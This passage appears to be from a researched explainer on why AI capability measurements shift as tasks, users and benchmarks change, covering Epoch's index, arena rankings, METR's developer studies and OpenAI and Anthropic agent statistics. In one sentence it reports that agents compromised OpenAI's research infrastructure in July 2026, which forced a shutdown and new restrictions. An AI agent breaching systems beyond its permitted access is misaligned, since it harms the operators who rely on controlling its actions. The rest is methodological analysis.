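Epoch's formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images, where several Gemini models did better than predicted. If new benchmarks contain more coding, the estimated gap between such models can change even though the models themselves have not changed. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore estimates four skills. This approach describes models in more detail but requires enough results for each skill.

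Linking also assumes that the anchors stay equally difficult for agents of the same ability. Co-evolution breaks this assumption when developers train agents on the anchors or on tasks designed to resemble them. In the example, suppose the new agent solves 73% of the anchors only because it has seen the answers, and its true ability is still 0. The calculation then overstates its ability by one unit. It also puts the difficulty of version 2's other tasks at 2 instead of 1, and the error carries over to later versions linked through those tasks.

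The anchor scores alone can't reveal this, because they fit the formula perfectly. Running the old agent on version 2 would reveal it, because the agent would solve 27% of the other tasks, the same as the new agent, instead of the 12% expected if the link were right. Another check is to change the anchors. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the cost of AI adjusted for quality, fits its scale to ten anchor benchmarks, then holds them fixed while adding the rest. It repeats the analysis with different anchors to look for contamination.

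Selecting tasks by agents' failures also biases ability estimates against the agents used for the selection. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) drops every question that its three best reference models all answer correctly, then estimates ability from the rest, with each question's difficulty fixed at its earlier value. Fixing the difficulties keeps the scale constant but doesn't remove this bias, because the reference models got every dropped question right, while another model got some of them wrong.

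These problems affect estimates of the speed of progress as well as rankings. Ho and colleagues found that capability growth nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale. But in simulations with no acceleration, their method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the 2024 acceleration may be an artefact, because each benchmark depends on the models that existed when it was created.

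### Prompt mixes in open arenas

In an open arena such as Chatbot Arena, users supply the tasks. They enter any prompt and vote for the better of two answers, and the site converts the votes into Elo ratings. Leaked prompts are less of a problem because users keep adding new ones, but nobody controls how often each kind of request appears.

In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who keep adding models that top the Elo ratings. Over 32 trials, the models increasingly specialized in whichever skills were most common in the initial prompts. If 70% of prompts test coding and 30% test writing, an improvement in coding raises the average score more than twice as much as an equal improvement in writing. Adding the prompts that best separated the existing models narrowed both the models and the prompts further.

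Their alternative extends Nash averaging to a game with three players. One picks a prompt, a "king" picks a model, and a "rebel" picks a rival model. The king and the rebel each score higher when their model gives the better answer, but the rebel is penalized if both pick the same model. The prompt player scores higher when one answer is clearly better than the other. At equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by always picking that model instead.

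Copying a prompt gives the prompt player no new option, but it can change which of several equilibria a method selects. For example, a rule that spreads probability evenly would give prompts A and B half each, but if someone added a copy of B, B and its copy would together get two-thirds. Liu and colleagues avoid this by measuring how similar the options are and treating copies as one.

They tested the method on 17 models and 500 real prompts, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, Gemini fell from first place to well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so its first place is weak evidence of quality, but the comparison still shows that the copies affected the Elo ranking more than the equilibrium ranking.

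Ignoring repetition is useful when someone floods an arena with near-identical prompts, although the guarantee is exact only for perfect copies. It is less suitable when thousands of users need help with the same kind of task, because an average over their prompts reflects how well a model would serve them, and the equilibrium rating discards that information.

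## Records from deployed systems

The operator of a deployed system rarely controls which tasks arrive and can't easily rerun last year's tasks. But the system's records cover real work, and a few studies have measured how users and tasks change in response to a system in use.

### The effect of position on a page

Performative power is a firm's ability to change people's behaviour. To measure it, Hardt and colleagues suggest starting with the effect of reordering content, which any platform that ranks content can do. A platform scores items on a fine scale but has only a few slots on the page, so two items with nearly equal scores may land in first and second place. If one gets many more clicks, its position probably explains most of the difference.

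The platform could swap the top two items for every user by adjusting its scores slightly. The average effect of position is therefore a lower bound on performative power, provided one user's clicks don't affect another's. An investigator can estimate this effect from existing records, without the platform's help.

Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Moritz Hardt later tested position effects in online search. Their 2024 experiment, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention in their survey, used a browser extension that randomly rearranged results and recorded clicks. Random arrangement rules out the possibility that the first result gets more clicks because it is better.

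Position effects can make a ranking look better than it is. Suppose two search results are equally useful, but whichever comes first gets 30% of the clicks and the other gets 18%. Judging by clicks, users will seem to prefer whichever result the search engine put first. Showing the two in random order would give each an average of 24%.

Field measurements of this kind give only a lower bound on how much a platform can steer its users, so they can show that it is able to steer them but can't show that its ability to do so is small.

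### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Records can also mislead when people treat some cases differently from others. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which improved their outcomes.

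Suppose 5% of asthma patients died under intensive care, 20% would have died at home, and 11% of other patients died. A test on more records from the same hospitals would confirm the model's prediction that asthma patients were at low risk, because doctors had given those patients intensive care too. The error would appear only after a hospital followed the model's advice and sent asthma patients home.

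The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they couldn't see what similar patterns it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later found the asthma pattern again with a model that shows each feature's effect separately, so doctors can spot such a pattern and remove it.

An AI agent's record can have the same flaw if people supervise the agent more closely on difficult tasks. In its September 2026 report, OpenAI found that over half of its coding agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The overall success rate on these tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well the agents would do alone.

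### Developers who don't want to work without AI

Random assignment normally solves this problem, but only for the tasks that people are willing to include in the experiment. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran into this limitation when it studied experienced open-source developers. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. In the first study, from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

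A second study began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first study (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). In February 2026, METR (2026) called these results an unreliable signal and announced that it was changing the study's design.

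More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

This biases the estimate downward as the tools improve. Suppose 60% of a developer's work consists of tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and AI saves 30% on the rest. If the developer submits everything, the estimated average saving is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30 = 15%. A year later, AI saves 60% on the second kind of task, and the developer no longer submits any of them. The estimate falls to 5%, which is correct for the submitted tasks, but the true average across all the developer's work has risen to 0.6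 × 5 + 0.4 × 60 = 27%.

This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks benefit most from AI. METR's first study gives some reason to doubt this, because its participants substantially overestimated how much AI was helping them. But they could misjudge the size of the benefit and still know which tasks benefit most, which is enough to push the estimate down.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, work without AI looks faster than it is, which again hides some of AI's benefit. Other problems could exaggerate the benefit. Developers told METR that they attempted different kinds of task when they had agents. An agent may save ten hours on a tool that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and those hours overstate the tool's value. Developers who ran several agents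 at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much AI's benefit grew between the studies. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gives more weight to the tasks and developers with large savings, and finds a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% overall. This weighting is meant to produce high values, to explore the effect of selection, so the 20% is not a best guess. Reweighting also cannot recover the savings on tasks that developers never submitted.

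### Research tasks handed to agents

OpenAI's records concern the tasks that its researchers did choose to give to agents. In November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed such tasks without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

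Sorting tasks by length removes one source of error, but OpenAI did not hold the mix of tasks constant within each length class. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the figures do not isolate changes in capability. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also gives better choices about what to delegate as a possible cause of the change in the figures.

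Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. In its earlier report, OpenAI had found that researchers were using agents noticeably more for monitoring, so the mix of tasks may well have shifted towards work that agents do well.

At least 43% of the mix of tasks would have to change to explain the whole 23-point rise without any improvement in the agents, and that would be a large change in seven months. This figure is 23/54, and it assumes that success rates for different kinds of task are at most 54 points apart (79 − 25). The calculation is rough, because some tasks are surely easier or harder than the two kinds compared here, and researchers can learn to pick the easier ones within each kind.

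Greater trust in an agent can also raise its recorded rate of unaided success, because researchers step in less often. Suppose an agent would complete 60% of its tasks if left alone, but researchers step in during half of its runs, more or less at random. If those runs don't count as unaided successes, the recorded rate is 30%. If researchers later step in during only a quarter of runs, the rate rises to 45%, even though the agent and the tasks haven't changed.

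At least one change, which the agents' own behaviour caused, may have made some tasks harder in October than in March. In July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service used for training. It restored the service with significant new restrictions, and research teams had to reconfigure their workflows.

The figures support the claim that agents finished a much larger share of the two-to-four-hour tasks they received in October than in March, which is what a manager planning the work needs to know. Better agents are probably a large part of the reason, since the mix of tasks would otherwise have had to change a great deal. But the figures don't show that October's agents could do twice as many of March's tasks.

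### Counting work that people kept for themselves

A success rate on delegated tasks leaves out the tasks that people chose not to delegate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead presents an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated that work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

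Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous.

Researchers can't raise this index simply by delegating only the easy tasks, because the tasks they keep still count. The index weights each task by the human working time it takes, according to The Rundown AI. If Anthropic applied the same July list and weights to both months, the rise can't come from a change in the mix of tasks. A July list may still favour the later month, since by then people had probably started some kinds of work because Claude could do them. The index also measures who does the work rather than how well they do it, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

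### Do people bring harder tasks as they gain trust?

In *New building blocks for understanding AI use*, Anthropic (2026) compared its usage records from November 2025, mostly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with METR's fixed set of tasks. It looked for the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeded half the time:

| Source of tasks | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| METR's fixed tasks | 2 hours |
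| Business use through Anthropic's programming interface | about 3.5 hours |
| Conversations on Claude.ai | about 19 hours |

Anthropic gives two reasons for the gap. Users can break a long task into steps and correct the model as it goes, and they bring tasks they are fairly confident will work. The second reason might also explain why Claude succeeded almost as often at tasks that required a college degree (66%) as at those that required less than a high-school education (70%). If people bring only the difficult tasks they expect to succeed, the difficult tasks in the record will look easier than difficult tasks in general. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, which is a further reason to treat these rates with caution.

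A later report, *Learning curves*, by Anthropic (2026), compares newer users with those who had signed up at least six months earlier. For every extra year since sign-up, the education needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost a year. The longer-term users also succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. Among people doing the same narrowly defined task, the gap was about 3 points, so part of the difference came from the choice of task. Adding controls for the model, the country and the type of use raised the gap to about 4 points.

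We would expect this if people learn what to ask for and then ask for more. But the report compares different people at one time. Those who signed up early may always have had harder problems, and those who got poor results may have left. Following the same users from their first week, including those who quit, would let us tell these explanations apart.

The average task on Claude.ai became slightly easier between November 2025 and February 2026. The education needed to understand the prompts fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations. New users were asking about sports and home maintenance, while programmers were moving their work from Claude.ai to other Anthropic products. The average difficulty could therefore fall even if each user brought harder tasks over time.

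Trust may also change how long people let agents work. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled in three months, as the first section described. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the rise was smooth, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump with each release. It also finds that experienced users more often let the agent act without approving each step. Growing trust and more ambitious requests would both fit this pattern.

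### Holding the tasks constant

The easiest remedy is to reweight new results to match an earlier mix of tasks. In the example from the first section, the better agent solved 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones, but scored 55% because 80% of its tasks were hard. To restore the original even mix, an analyst counts each easy task 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each hard task 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. The score becomes 70%, which can be compared with the first agent's 60%.

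Reweighting requires no new runs, but it gets less precise as old kinds of task become rare. With 1,000 new tasks, of which 200 are easy, the reweighted score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The standard error rises to about 2.6 points if only 20 are easy, and if none are, the score for the old mix can't be estimated. Reweighting also can't correct for differences the categories don't capture, such as those that arise when researchers learn which monitoring jobs to hand over.

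Random assignment also controls for hidden differences. An operator can keep the old agent running and send each incoming task to the old or the new one at random. Users must choose their tasks before they know which agent they will get, or they may hold some back, as developers in METR's study did. The operator has to maintain the old system, and users get what is probably a worse agent for about half their tasks.

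The choice of what to randomize also determines what the experiment measures. In the example, randomizing tasks would measure the 10-point gain on the current mix of tasks. Randomizing users and giving them months to adjust would let each agent attract its own mix, so the experiment would measure the 5-point fall. METR is considering a version in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. It expects this design to reduce the selection of tasks but increase the selection of developers, and to have less statistical power because a study has far fewer developers than tasks.

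The third method is to keep a fixed sample of old tasks and rerun it with each new agent. For OpenAI's two-to-four-hour class, this would fill in the missing parts of a cross-time test:

| | Tasks from March | Tasks from October |
|---|---|---|
| Agents from March | 23% | ? |
| Agents from October | ? | 46% |

If October's agents solved 40% of March's tasks, most of the rise would come from greater ability. If they solved 25%, most of it would come from different tasks or from changes in how people worked with the agents. With a random sample of 200 tasks, the standard error of each rate would be at most about 3.5 percentage points, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart.

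The tasks are hard to preserve. The operator has to save the code, data, tools and permissions as they were in March, along with a reliable way to check the result. Some tasks also depended on answers a researcher gave during the work, which someone would have to supply again. The solutions to March's tasks are probably now part of the company's code, so a new agent might find them there or have already trained on them. A March sample also contains only the work researchers trusted agents with in March, so it can't measure progress on the harder work they have handed over since.
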